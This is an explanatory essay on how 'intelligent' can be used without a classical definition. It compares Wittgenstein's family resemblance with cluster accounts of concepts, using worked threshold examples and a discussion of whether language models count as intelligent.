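# Family resemblance, cluster and prototype accounts of intelligence

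## Judging intelligence without an agreed definition

Intelligence is, loosely, what makes a person or an animal good at thinking, learning and solving problems. Psychologists have had a usable test of it since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published theirs in France, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Neither group has agreed on a definition. People still use the word with fair success, for example when they judge that one dog is more intelligent than another or that a brick is not intelligent at all. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed family resemblance, cluster and prototype accounts to explain how people can use a word this way without a definition. On all three accounts, no single feature defines "intelligent", and people apply the word based on several features at once.

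These accounts compete with an older and simpler idea, the classical definition, which is a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. For example, a number is even if it is a whole number and dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder. The number 7 is not even because dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder, while 1,048 meets both conditions and so is even. Deciding either case requires no other information about the number, and no weighing up or judgement.

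A definition can be too broad, covering things the word plainly doesn't apply to, or too narrow, excluding things it plainly does apply to. A single counterexample is enough to show either fault. Proposed definitions of intelligence tend to have at least one of these faults, and often both.

### How many definitions there are

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading investigators what they thought intelligence was, and printed fourteen answers. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with twenty-four experts in *What Is Intelligence?* (1986). Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the book included a scheme of fifty-five categories for sorting the definitions. They suspect that experts' views had grown further apart between the two surveys.

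*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest of these collections. It has 18 entries from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter think the variety is partly an illusion, since many entries express the same idea in different words. They have a point, but the entries also differ in which features they mention. Of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 12 mention learning by name and only four mention adapting. Half of the AI researchers mention goals, compared with two of the 35 psychologists. No feature appears in every definition, and which ones an author includes seems to depend a good deal on the author's field.

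The choice of definition can also decide practical questions, such as whether current AI systems have artificial general intelligence (roughly, ability as broad as a human's). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, on the profile of abilities that psychologists test in humans, or on efficiency in learning new skills. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether the systems replace workers. Only one person did the scoring, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Better systems might satisfy all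 five families of definition for a while, but the families would still measure different things.

### Where single-feature definitions fail

Lewis Terman, one of the fourteen contributors to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. He observed that people of very low ability can see, hear, react to a signal or steer a car about as well as a genius can, and concluded that the differences that matter must lie in higher abilities. That is a sensible way to decide what to test in schoolchildren, but as a definition it is too narrow, because it excludes nearly every animal and much human cleverness. A mechanic who can find any fault by ear but is hopeless at verbal puzzles is a counterexample. Thorndike, in the same symposium, counted good thinking about a machine or a crop as intellect too, and called the abstract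 kind only the "more intellectual variety". Terman's definition also leaves open what counts as thinking. A computer algebra program handles abstract symbols, but deciding whether it *thinks* is no easier than deciding whether it is intelligent.

Adaptation is the more popular candidate, but it covers too much. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, pointed out that ants, bees and wasps adapt to their surroundings almost entirely by instinct. A century later Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tested six definitions and raised the same objection, citing bacteria, viruses that infect several host species, and tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and crushing pressure. Chen also cites jumping spiders, which vary their hunting movements to suit the prey. That example is weaker than the others, because flexible hunting leads some people to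 call an animal intelligent. Chen also objects that adaptation is always to an existing environment, so defining intelligence as adaptation gives too little weight to planning ahead.

Defenders of adaptation as the defining feature of intelligence reply that all the other abilities serve it. The 2021 paper *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* grants that the 1921 experts also named abstract thinking, judgement and learning, but argues that people reason and learn in order to adapt. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, from 2019, goes further, claiming that without adaptation there is little or nothing resembling intelligence. If that is right, adaptation is necessary for intelligence, but a classical definition also needs sufficient conditions. Adaptation is not sufficient, because fur and teeth also serve it and are not forms of intelligence.

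The other reply is to accept the supposed counterexamples. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. He accepts that plants are therefore intelligent, and so is an amoeba that swallows a food cyst and rejects a sand grain of the same size. "Life itself is intelligent," he writes. He can say this without contradiction. A counterexample from ordinary use has force only against a definition meant to fit ordinary use, and scientists are allowed to change what a word means. Chen takes an account of when they should do so from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one "explication". In Carnap's example, zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales and seals, and the gain in scientific usefulness justified the departure from ordinary use.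 Trewavas's definition has a serious drawback. If every living thing is intelligent, the word no longer separates a chimpanzee from a cabbage, and biologists will need another word that does.

Colvin himself proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to learn, which he preferred because it would exclude instinct. Walter Dearborn proposed much the same in the 1921 symposium. But honeybees, one of Colvin's examples of instinct, learn which flowers are worth visiting, and Trewavas cites evidence that amoebae learn by association. A spam filter that adjusts its estimates with each new message learns too. So the definition includes much of what it was meant to exclude. It also excludes too much, because a person whose brain injury prevents new lasting memories may still reason, plan and converse well. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) point out in *Defining intelligence* that learning is only one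 of many parts of human intelligence.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On a plain reading, this includes a dim but wealthy king, who gets what he wants almost anywhere because other people think for him. The definition given by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, excludes the king because it counts only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Gignac and Szodorai object that Legg and Hutter do not require the goals to be new to the agent. Long drilling can produce success at familiar goals, which they would call achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Chen raises a related objection to definitions based on reward, that a good result does not show whether the agent foresaw it or was lucky.

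The natural response is to add conditions until the counterexamples stop. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition for machines substitutes computational algorithms for those processes. This is a better definition than most, but it depends heavily on the word "novel", which is hard to pin down. They illustrate fair scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which a person can answer only if they have met the word before. They could reply that the question is new even if the word isn't, but then someone has to decide how new a task must be. That is a matter of degree, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

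A long run of failures is evidence against a classical definition of intelligence, but it does not prove that one is impossible, and Legg and Hutter call the pessimism of others too strong. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, defends a middle position. He looks for an "essence", a feature that everyone can accept as necessary, and leaves the disputed features open. For intelligence he tentatively proposes adaptivity. He also thinks that the existing definitions describe three different things: acting rationally here and now, improving over a lifetime, and having a full range of abilities that includes language, feelings and collaboration. If so, some of the disagreement is between people who are defining different things. Even if Rosenbloom is right about the essence, it can only rule out systems that fail to adapt, and does not settle whether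 a system that adapts is intelligent.

### Three alternatives

Some published definitions of intelligence already seem non-classical. Fifty-two experts signed a statement that intelligence "among other things" involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is only a list of examples. But each example is a plausible criterion, meaning a feature that counts towards calling something intelligent, whether or not it is required. The signatories don't explain how the criteria combine, so a reader can't use the statement to decide whether a person who reasons well but plans badly is intelligent.

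Family resemblance is a pattern of overlapping similarities among the things a word covers, with no feature common to all of them. The idea comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and describes how people use a word.

A cluster concept applies when something meets enough of the criteria on a list, and no single criterion is required. This gives a rule for applying the word, but someone has to decide what counts as enough.

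A prototype is a summary of the features of a category's best or ideal example. In prototype accounts, people sort things by comparing them with this summary. The psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed such an account for the category "intelligent person".

The accounts serve different purposes, so different evidence bears on them. A feature shared by everything people call intelligent would count against family resemblance. An experiment can count against the prototype account by showing that people do not sort things by comparing them with a prototype. Usage can refute a cluster rule meant as a description, but if the rule is a proposal, the question is whether adopting it would be wise. A person can accept more than one of the accounts, or one without the others. For instance, overlapping similarities in the use of a word do not determine where to put a cluster rule's threshold.

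### Borderline cases, degrees and ignorance

Thorndike guessed that people who sort human behaviour by whether it mainly involves intellect, character or skill would agree in "say, ninety per cent of the cases". He added that they might agree very seldom if they tried to make the division absolute. The ninety per cent is an impression, not a measurement, but many words follow the same pattern, with most cases easy to classify and some remaining hard. Cases can be hard for different reasons, and it helps to identify the reason before arguing about a case.

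Sometimes people just lack the information they need to judge intelligence. Chen describes two AI agents, one of which may have had the contents of an intelligence test in its training data. An observer who sees only the scores can't tell how far they reflect ability, but can find out by inspecting the data or setting new questions.

A case is borderline for a word when competent speakers who know the facts can neither clearly apply the word nor clearly deny it. Someone could count every hair on the head of a man with thinning hair and still not know whether to call him bald. The jumping spider may be a borderline case for "intelligent", because a complete record of its hunting might leave a careful observer as hesitant as before. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that the word has a sharp boundary even here, but that nobody can discover it. On their view, a borderline case does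 involve ignorance, but further tests of the spider would not remove it.

Graded membership is the theory that things belong to some categories to a degree, instead of simply belonging or not. The existence of borderline cases does not establish it. Someone who hesitates over whether a spider is intelligent could describe that hesitation by saying that the spider is intelligent to degree 0.4, that the question has no answer, or that it has an answer nobody can know.

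Graded membership is also easy to confuse with variation among members. A woman who is 195 centimetres tall is taller than one who is 185, but both are plainly tall, and the first does not belong to the category of tall people more fully than the second. Similarly, a gifted physicist may be more intelligent than her neighbour even though both count fully as intelligent.

### Two tasks

That last example involves two separate judgements. Chen reports that Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes from concepts that compare them, and Chen's examples include "intelligent" and "more intelligent". Anyone with a list of criteria for intelligence can use it to decide whether a system is intelligent or whether one system is more intelligent than another.

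One system can be more intelligent than another even when there is no answer to whether either is intelligent. Suppose that two warehouse robots are scored from 0 to 10 on reasoning, learning, planning and language, and that nothing else counts towards intelligence. Robot A scores 3, 4, 3 and 0, and Robot B scores 3, 6, 3 and 0. Each set of scores is a profile, which lists a system's standing on each criterion separately. Informed people might be unsure whether to call either robot intelligent. But B learns better than A and matches it on everything else, so anyone who accepts that learning counts should say that B is more intelligent, without first having to find the boundary of "intelligent".

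One robot can be more intelligent than the other even if neither is intelligent. In the same way, one of two short men is usually taller than the other, though neither is tall.

It can be easy to tell that two people are intelligent but hard to tell which is more intelligent. A mathematician may be far better at proofs, for example, while a diplomat is far better at reading people. Comparing their intelligence requires deciding how much each ability should count.

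## Family resemblance: starting from clear examples

Ludwig Wittgenstein set out the idea of family resemblance in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 65, an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has described many uses of language without explaining what language is. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that the things people call language don't share any single feature that explains why they have the same name. People use one word for them because they are related to each other in many different ways.

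Wittgenstein's main example is the word "game". He tells the reader to look and see whether all games have something in common, rather than assume that they must. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. Patience is a card game for one, so the player has no opponent. Tennis and chess both take skill, but the skills are very different. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein compares these similarities to the ones between members of a family, who may resemble each other in build, eye colour, gait or temperament without all sharing any one trait.

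Wittgenstein also compares extending a concept to spinning a thread. A thread gets its strength from the overlap of many fibres, and no single fibre has to run its whole length. The critic could answer that games do have something in common, because each has at least one feature from the list. Wittgenstein calls this playing with words, like saying that something does run through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres.

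A word that people use in this way has no fixed boundary, and Wittgenstein denies that this is a fault. He thinks people don't know the boundary of "game" because nobody has drawn one. Epistemicists, who believe in sharp but undiscoverable boundaries, would disagree. Anyone can draw a boundary for a special purpose, just as someone can decide that a pace is 75 centimetres, but people could measure in paces before that. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area, and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that the instruction "Stand roughly there" works if the speaker points.

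Wittgenstein also concludes that a person can teach someone what a game is by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called "games". He regards this as a proper explanation, not a substitute for a definition that the teacher has failed to find. The learner is meant to go on using the examples in a certain way.

Wittgenstein surveyed some examples of games and found no feature common to them all, but someone more ingenious might still find one. Prien (2004), in *Family Resemblances*, argues that Wittgenstein didn't need to prove that no common feature exists. On Prien's reading, he only had to answer the arguments that one *must* exist, such as the argument that people would not otherwise use the same word.

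### A chain of cases

The same exercise works for intelligence. We can start with a crow that uses a stick to pull a grub out of a log, a mathematician, a language model that people use only through text, and a chess program like the one that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied mostly on rules its programmers wrote.

| Feature | Crow | Mathematician | Language model | Chess program |
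|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves practical problems with its body | yes | yes | no | no |
| Learns from examples or experience | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Converses in a human language | no | yes | yes | no |
| Solves problems that have formal rules | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Solves some problems faster than any person | no | no | yes | yes |

The crow and the mathematician share two of these features, the mathematician and the language model share three, and the language model and the chess program share two. The crow and the chess program share none, so no feature appears in all four columns. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis later turned this kind of comparison into a numerical measure.

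All four solve problems, but a pocket calculator does too, and few people call one intelligent. Wittgenstein was looking for a common feature that *makes* people use the same word. All games are activities, for example, but so is washing up, so being an activity doesn't explain why people call something a game.

A more serious limitation is that the table's overlaps connect the crow to the chess program by small steps but don't show that "intelligent" applies to the program. Everyone already calls chess and tennis games, whereas people disagree about whether chess programs and language models are intelligent.

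### The objection that resemblance has no stopping point

The chain continues. A chess program resembles a pocket calculator, because both apply formal rules faster than any person. A calculator resembles an abacus, since people do sums with both, and an abacus looks rather like a bead necklace. A necklace is not intelligent, but the resemblances don't determine where in the chain the word "intelligent" stops applying. Prien makes the same point about games. A walk resembles football and tennis in that it exercises the body and people do it for recreation rather than for any practical use, but it isn't a game.

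The problem is general, because any two things resemble each other in some respect. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras remarks that even white resembles black in a way. The blog Evolving Thoughts cites this remark alongside the philosopher Nelson Goodman's description of similarity as "insidious". Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) is the usual modern reference for this suspicion of similarity. J. E. Bellaimey (1990) called the difficulty the under-determination of extension, where a word's extension is the set of things it applies to.

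Protagoras adds that it is unfair to call things alike because of one small similarity. Requiring many similarities helps only if someone first decides which properties to count. Otherwise even a crow and a brick would qualify as alike, since both weigh less than one tonne, less than two tonnes, less than three tonnes and so on.

In *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, Mandelbaum (1965) raised a related objection. *Mandelbaum: Criticism of Anti-Essentialism in Art* reports that he took Wittgenstein to be discussing properties that things directly exhibit. Art might therefore still be definable by relational properties, which depend on a thing's connections to other things. An artist's purpose is a plausible example, since nobody can see it just by looking at the canvas. The article replies that Mandelbaum ignored Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing something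 and seeing it *as* something.

Gert (1995), in *Family resemblances and criteria*, points out that the Churchills resemble one another because they belong to the same family, not the other way around. A stranger with the Churchill jaw is still not a Churchill. Gert thinks that Wittgenstein never made the mistake of treating resemblance as what makes something a member, and that he may have meant resemblances as excellent but fallible evidence that a word applies. Resemblance can mislead in the same way when we judge intelligence. If one student worked out the answers and another copied them, a judge who compared only the answers would miss that difference in how they were produced.

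### Four replies

One reply is to start from agreed examples. Prien notes that the resemblance account seems to lead to a regress. If chess is a game because it resembles other games, something has to make those other things games. The regress ends if speakers accept some cases without arguing for them. For "intelligent", these could include a person who reasons well, learns quickly and plans sensibly. But agreed examples don't limit what else the term covers, since a walk also resembles the agreed examples of games.

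Contrasting categories do more to stop it. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that people apply a word by looking both for similarity to its examples and for dissimilarity to things outside it. In his example, a bird that looks a good deal like a goose is not a goose if it looks more like a swan. Similarly, a walk is more like a bicycle ride or a swim than like chess. A pocket calculator shares something with a mathematician, but much more with an adding machine or a slide rule, which people regard as merely mechanical. These contrasts are enough to exclude the necklace and probably the calculator. They work less well for the chess program, which resembles a strong human player in its moves and a calculator in how it finds them, so a judge still has to decide which similarity is greater.

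Another reply appeals to speakers' shared training. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines being asked to show some children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The protest can be right even if that person hadn't thought of dice beforehand. When a word causes trouble, Wittgenstein advises asking how we learned it. People who learned a word from similar examples tend to agree about new cases without having a rule, but this agreement is reliable only for cases fairly close to those examples. Most adults today learned the word "intelligent" from people and animals, long before they could have met a language model.

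Prien thinks Wittgenstein's remarks about the thread concern this situation, where existing words don't fit something new. He imagines mathematicians who have just discovered complex numbers, which involve square roots of negative numbers. Until then, they could arrange all numbers in order of size, but complex numbers don't fit into that order. They can still add and multiply complex numbers, so they extend the word "number" to cover them. On this account, resemblance is necessary for extending a word but not sufficient. The new thing creates the need for a change, and its similarities determine which word people extend, if they extend one at all. Prien discusses an earlier version by H. Wennerberg, who called the extension a decision, though not a completely arbitrary one.

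This deals with the walk example, because nobody needed a new classification for walks. It also fits language models fairly well, because they have some abilities that used to occur only alongside others they lack. But Prien admits that people could have coined a new word instead of extending an old one, and the same is true for language models. He also admits that he is attributing to Wittgenstein an empirical claim about how languages change, which someone could test and find false. He thinks Wittgenstein offered it only as an example of the kind of answer that would make sense.

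The last reply is that our purpose determines which similarities matter. A school looking for a tutor cares whether a candidate can hold a conversation, while a farmer who wants help with the harvest cares more about whether it can pick fruit. Neither cares that a crow and a brick both weigh less than a tonne. Purposes quickly remove most irrelevant similarities, but they can also introduce new ones. A computing museum has good reason to group language models with calculators, but that grouping has nothing to do with intelligence. So a purpose helps only when combined with examples of what the word covers.

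Together, the four replies rule out the absurd extensions without setting an exact boundary, and Wittgenstein would have been content with that. The objection still succeeds against anyone who offers "it resembles the clear cases" as a complete rule for applying a word.

### Wittgenstein on thinking machines

In section 359 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think, which is close to asking whether it could be intelligent. He also asks whether the human body counts as such a machine, and answers that it comes as close as possible to being one. In section 360 an imagined speaker objects that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein replies that this isn't an empirical statement. He says that people describe only "a human being and what is like one" as thinking, though they also say it of dolls and spirits. He advises looking at the word "think"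 as a tool.

Readers disagree about whether these remarks are hostile to artificial intelligence. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these readers into antagonists and compatibilists, and sides with the compatibilists. He grants that the early Wittgenstein sounds like an opponent. In the Blue Book, which Wittgenstein dictated to students in 1933–34, he compared saying that a machine thinks to saying that the number 3 has a colour. He thought the sentence seemed to make no sense, so no invention could make it true. But the same book describes thinking as operating with signs, which computers do. Wittgenstein later called "thinking" a fluid concept, and wrote that Alan Turing's machines "are humans who calculate".

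Among the antagonists, Hubert Dreyfus argued that language depends on a form of life, a shared human way of living, which nobody can program. Stuart Shanker took Wittgenstein to be attacking mechanistic views of the mind, which can't account for the difference between calculating correctly and incorrectly. Gerard Casey reconstructed an argument from section 360: people can say that something thinks only if it is sufficiently like a human being, machines are not sufficiently like human beings, and so people can't say that machines think. Casey himself pointed out that the argument rules out thinking machines for good only if machines can never be sufficiently like human beings, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance.

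Casey's criticism seems right, and it fits the family resemblance account. "Sufficiently like a human being" has no fixed boundary either, and the machines keep changing. The weaker premise, that present machines are too unlike us, could be true one year and false a few years later.

Penco thinks that if thinking is operating with signs, and understanding a language is mastering a technique, then it is very hard to deny that chatbots think. Their technique differs from ours, just as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird, and he lists three differences. Children learn to speak from little language, while language models need enormous amounts. Children begin with perception, feelings and physical contact and only reach abstract ideas years later, while a model gets technical and literary writing from the start. And a model sorts its material into patterns that people may be unable to grasp.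 Penco concludes that these differences stretch words like "thinking" and "understanding" almost to breaking point. But all three concern how a system learned or how it works inside, and he doesn't explain how much they should count against similar performance. Someone who judges intelligence only by performance could accept all three and still call the model intelligent.

*On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) applies Wittgenstein's method to the word "understand". Stokhof calls understanding a travelling concept, one that keeps its name but changes somewhat from one practice to another. A school pupil and a civil engineer can both understand calculus, though a teacher and an employer would test them differently. In a family resemblance concept, by contrast, the differences need not come from different practices. Stokhof treats understanding as an ability to do things, not as a hidden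 mental state, and therefore as a matter of degree. He declines for this reason to say yes or no to whether AI systems understand.

Nobody calls an abacus intelligent, and Stokhof thinks the same goes for the TI-59, a programmable pocket calculator, although it could do sums that no person could. Its results are unpredictable in practice, but people wrote its rules and know them. A lottery machine is unpredictable in a deeper way, and nobody credits it with understanding either. Stokhof thinks people look for autonomy, which he describes as the ability to do something new that others can still make sense of. A good conversational partner does this by bringing up a related topic or a fresh point of view.

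Stokhof's other requirement is less convincing. He says that people accept a machine as a participant in a human practice only if the practice is close to core human concerns. This probably explains, as he argues, why chatbots caused more excitement than the 1997 chess victory. But people call the crow intelligent for pulling grubs out of logs, which is not a core human concern.

Stokhof is more cautious than Penco about chatbots. He argues that people's use of language is always tied to action. Someone who can say that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, but can't find either on a map, doesn't know where Amsterdam is. So if people say that a chatbot without a body understands language, they are splitting the concept in two. His argument resembles Dreyfus's, but he does not treat the human way of living as a permanent barrier. He sees no reason in principle why a system couldn't combine speech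 with physical action, and he leaves open whether that would reunite the concept. It would depend partly on whether people accept such systems into their practices, which he thinks they can decide.

### How to make a judgement

To see how to apply this account step by step, suppose a school is considering a language model as an algebra tutor, and the head teacher asks whether the model is intelligent enough to work without a teacher in the room.

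She should begin by listing clear and varied examples of people who could do the job. If she lists only university mathematicians, she will have assumed a definition without stating it. The list should also include a bright older pupil and a patient teacher with an ordinary degree.

Next she needs contrasting cases, preferably ones that resemble the clear cases in some obvious way. The answer key at the back of the textbook is nearly always right, and so is a pupil who has memorised it, but neither could tutor anyone. She learns from these cases that correct answers alone are not enough.

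Then she describes how the model resembles each group, specifically enough that she could turn out to be wrong. "Communicates well" is too vague, but she can check in an afternoon whether the model explains a step in a second way when the pupil doesn't follow the first. That ability distinguishes tutors from answer keys. She might also check whether the model notices when a mistake in algebra comes from a misunderstanding about fractions. Because of Gert's point about evidence, she should use problems that the model is unlikely to have seen before.

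Finally, she states what the judgement is for, ideally in writing and before she sees the results, so that she can't pick a purpose afterwards to suit the answer she wanted. The model's lack of a body doesn't matter for teaching algebra through a screen, but it would matter a great deal for supervising a chemistry practical.

She might conclude that, for teaching algebra, the model is much more like a good tutor than an answer key. A colleague who disagrees can propose another contrasting case or point out a difference she overlooked. If they agree on the examples, the facts and the purpose but still can't settle on an answer, they have probably found a borderline case.

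## Cluster concepts: which combinations of criteria are enough

A cluster account supplies a fixed list of relevant resemblances and a rule for how much resemblance is enough, both of which the head teacher lacked when she compared a language model with good tutors.

### From names to general words

The idea began as an account of proper names. Helliwell, in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, traces it to Wittgenstein's remarks, which the philosopher John Searle developed in "Proper Names" (1958). Wittgenstein's example was Moses, whom people describe as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt and as the child whom Pharaoh's daughter found in the Nile. Someone can stop believing one of these descriptions without concluding that Moses never existed, but that conclusion would be hard to avoid if nobody had ever fitted any of them.

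Searle held that a name like "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of the descriptions people associate with it, and he did not say how many are enough. Zvolenszky reports in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity* that when Searle asked whether names are logically connected with characteristics of the things they name, he answered "yes, in a loose sort of way". The looseness is useful because two historians can argue about whether Aristotle taught Alexander the Great without agreeing on which facts about Aristotle are essential.

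Douglas Gasking, a philosopher at Melbourne, wrote a long paper on the subject, "Clusters", in 1960. Two years later Hilary Putnam, in "The Analytic and the Synthetic", separated words with a single criterion, such as "bachelor", from cluster words such as "crow", which applies to an albino crow even though it isn't black. Putnam thought that some scientific terms work similarly, except that the cluster consists of laws, and he called these law-cluster concepts. Physicists used to define kinetic energy as half an object's mass times the square of its velocity. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, that formula is only an approximation for low speeds, but physicists kept the concept of kinetic energy because the formula was just one member of the cluster and most of the other principles survived.

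How many criteria must be met matters much more for general words than for names. A name is supposed to pick out one individual, so speakers can settle for whoever fits the descriptions best, and someone else rarely fits nearly as well. "Intelligent" can apply to nothing or to billions of things, and each has to qualify separately, so a pebble isn't intelligent just because it meets the criteria better than the other pebbles on a beach. Different things can also qualify by meeting different criteria, whereas the descriptions of Aristotle are all meant to fit one man.

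Saul Kripke later attacked the cluster account of names, pointing out that Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had never gone into philosophy or teaching. This objection is much weaker against a cluster account of "intelligent", because it is hard to see how something that met no criterion for intelligence could be intelligent.

### Gaut's account of art

The most careful modern version comes from Berys Gaut, who argued in "'Art' as a Cluster Concept" (2000) that "art" works this way. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, restate his account as four conditions:

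- Anything that meets all the criteria is art.
- Some smaller sets of criteria are also enough, though it may be indeterminate whether a particular set is.
- No single criterion is necessary.
- Anything that is art meets at least one criterion.

Gaut proposed ten criteria for art, including beauty, expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging, showing an individual point of view, skill, and the intention to make a work of art. He goes through the list to show that an artwork can lack any one of them. Ancient Egyptian art, on his view, isn't intellectually challenging, shows no concern for individuality and did not come from an artistic intention. It is still art because it is beautiful, skilful and expressive and belongs to an established form. Aesop's fables don't convey complex meanings, and Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* arguably isn't beautiful.

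He also says that a criterion counts towards calling something art "as a matter of conceptual necessity", which excludes mere correlations. Even if short-sighted people did slightly better on intelligence tests, short sight would not be a criterion for intelligence, because it is not part of what anyone means by the word.

On Gaut's account, some sets of six criteria might be enough and others not, since he does not claim that every set of six or seven will do. A threshold, which treats all sets of the same size alike, is therefore only one kind of cluster rule, though it is the simplest and the easiest to calculate with.

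### Six out of ten

Suppose that a list for intelligence has ten criteria. Five come from the statement that fifty-two experts signed: reasoning, planning, learning, thinking abstractly and comprehending complex ideas. The other five, chosen only for illustration, are conversing, improvising, adapting to new surroundings, understanding what others want and handling objects skilfully. A serious list would need better support, such as a survey. Suppose also that a system either meets a criterion or doesn't, and that meeting six is enough to count as intelligent.

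There are 210 ways to choose six criteria from ten. Each of these sets is only just sufficient, since removing any one criterion would make it insufficient. Larger sets also qualify: 120 with seven criteria, 45 with eight, 10 with nine, and one with all ten. In total, 386 of the 1,024 possible combinations are sufficient for intelligence.

Suppose an unusually clever rescue dog plans, learns, improvises, adapts, understands what others want and handles objects skilfully, while a legal program reasons, plans, learns, thinks abstractly, comprehends complex ideas and converses. Each meets six of the ten criteria, but they share only planning and learning. Any two systems that each meet six of the ten must share at least two, because their combined total of twelve exceeds the length of the list by two (2 × 6 − 10 = 2).

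The guarantee of a shared criterion covers only pairs. A person whose brain injury prevents both planning and new learning might meet the other eight criteria. That person would share at least one criterion with the dog and at least one with the program, but no criterion would be common to all three. So a cluster rule can produce the overlapping pattern that Wittgenstein described.

With a threshold of five, two things can both qualify without meeting even one criterion in common. Suppose the dog can't plan and the program learns nothing after its release. Each then meets five criteria, and they share none. The philosopher Simon Fokt notes that Gaut's account of art likewise allows two artworks to share no relevant properties. Anyone who finds this result absurd can avoid it by requiring more than half of the criteria on the list.

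If every clearly intelligent thing meets at least seven criteria, and every clearly unintelligent thing meets at most three, then any threshold from four to seven sorts the clear cases correctly. Judging by the clear cases alone, systems that meet four, five or six criteria are borderline. Choosing a single threshold would require a decision, for example by a regulator who needs a definite answer.

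The count also depends on how finely someone divides the list. Almost anything that comprehends complex ideas can think abstractly, so one underlying ability may earn two points. Merging the two criteria would reduce that to one. Counting every criterion equally can therefore still give some abilities more weight than others, and it is usually better to state those weights openly.

### When one criterion counts for more

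Most people would probably give reasoning more weight than handling objects. Suppose reasoning earns more than one point and each of the other nine criteria earns one. In the table, the threshold rises with the weight of reasoning, so a system that reasons always needs exactly five other criteria, while a system that can't reason needs more of them as the weight increases.

| Points for reasoning | Threshold | Other criteria a system needs if it can't reason | Smallest sufficient sets without reasoning |
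|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 84 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10, but only 9 exist | 0 |

In the last row, reasoning is necessary even though the rule doesn't explicitly require it. A criterion is necessary whenever the weights of all the other criteria add up to less than the threshold. Here the total weight is 14 and reasoning has a weight of 5, so the other criteria add up to 9, which is below the threshold of 10.

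In practice, reasoning becomes necessary one row earlier. A system that can't reason could still qualify with four points at stake, but only by meeting all nine other criteria. It would have to think abstractly and comprehend complex ideas without reasoning, and such a system is unlikely to exist. So anyone who claims that no criterion on a weighted list is necessary should check which combinations could actually occur, as well as add up the points. Choosing between rival weightings is a separate problem, which becomes pressing when the criteria conflict.

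A concept with a required criterion falls between a strict cluster concept and a classical one. The rule in the last row requires reasoning and any five of nine other criteria, so it has 126 smallest sufficient sets. Longworth and Scarantino drop Gaut's condition that no criterion is necessary, because they think one or two necessary conditions don't make a definition classical unless they are also jointly sufficient. Gaut himself had allowed an exception, accepting that an artwork must be the product of an action.

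### A definition with "or" in it

The six-out-of-ten rule can be written out in full as 210 alternatives joined by "or", the first being "reasons and plans and learns and thinks abstractly and comprehends complex ideas and converses". Philosophers call a definition of this form disjunctive. Stephen Davies suggested that a cluster account might amount to a disjunctive definition. That would conflict with Gaut's view that "art" is a cluster concept and so has no definition. Gaut defended his view against Davies and others in *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005).

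Part of the dispute is about the word "definition". Gaut counts only classical definitions, and no cluster account is one. Longworth and Scarantino count any statement of what makes something art, whatever its logical form. They propose that a concept C has a disjunctive definition if something is C exactly when it satisfies

(P and X) or Y

where P is one criterion, X is whatever has to accompany it, and Y stands for all the other sufficient sets. Neither side of the "or" may imply the other. In the intelligence example, P could be conversing, X the five other criteria in the clause above, and Y the remaining 209 clauses. If Y were empty, the result would be a classical definition.

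The whole formula is a necessary and sufficient condition, as the objection says, but Longworth and Scarantino reply that this is trivially true of every definition. A classical definition also requires each of its conditions separately. A counterexample to "all intelligent things converse" would refute a classical definition that included conversing, but it would leave 84 of the cluster formula's 210 clauses unaffected. The cluster account therefore differs from the classical one, but its defenders can't set an exact threshold and then say that intelligence is impossible to define.

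An exact threshold also removes one attraction of a cluster account, its ability to explain borderline cases. If all ten criteria are sharp, the 210-clause definition allows no borderline cases. Longworth and Scarantino therefore add that it is partly indeterminate which clauses are sufficient. They attribute this indeterminacy to the word's meaning, not to our ignorance of where the boundary lies.

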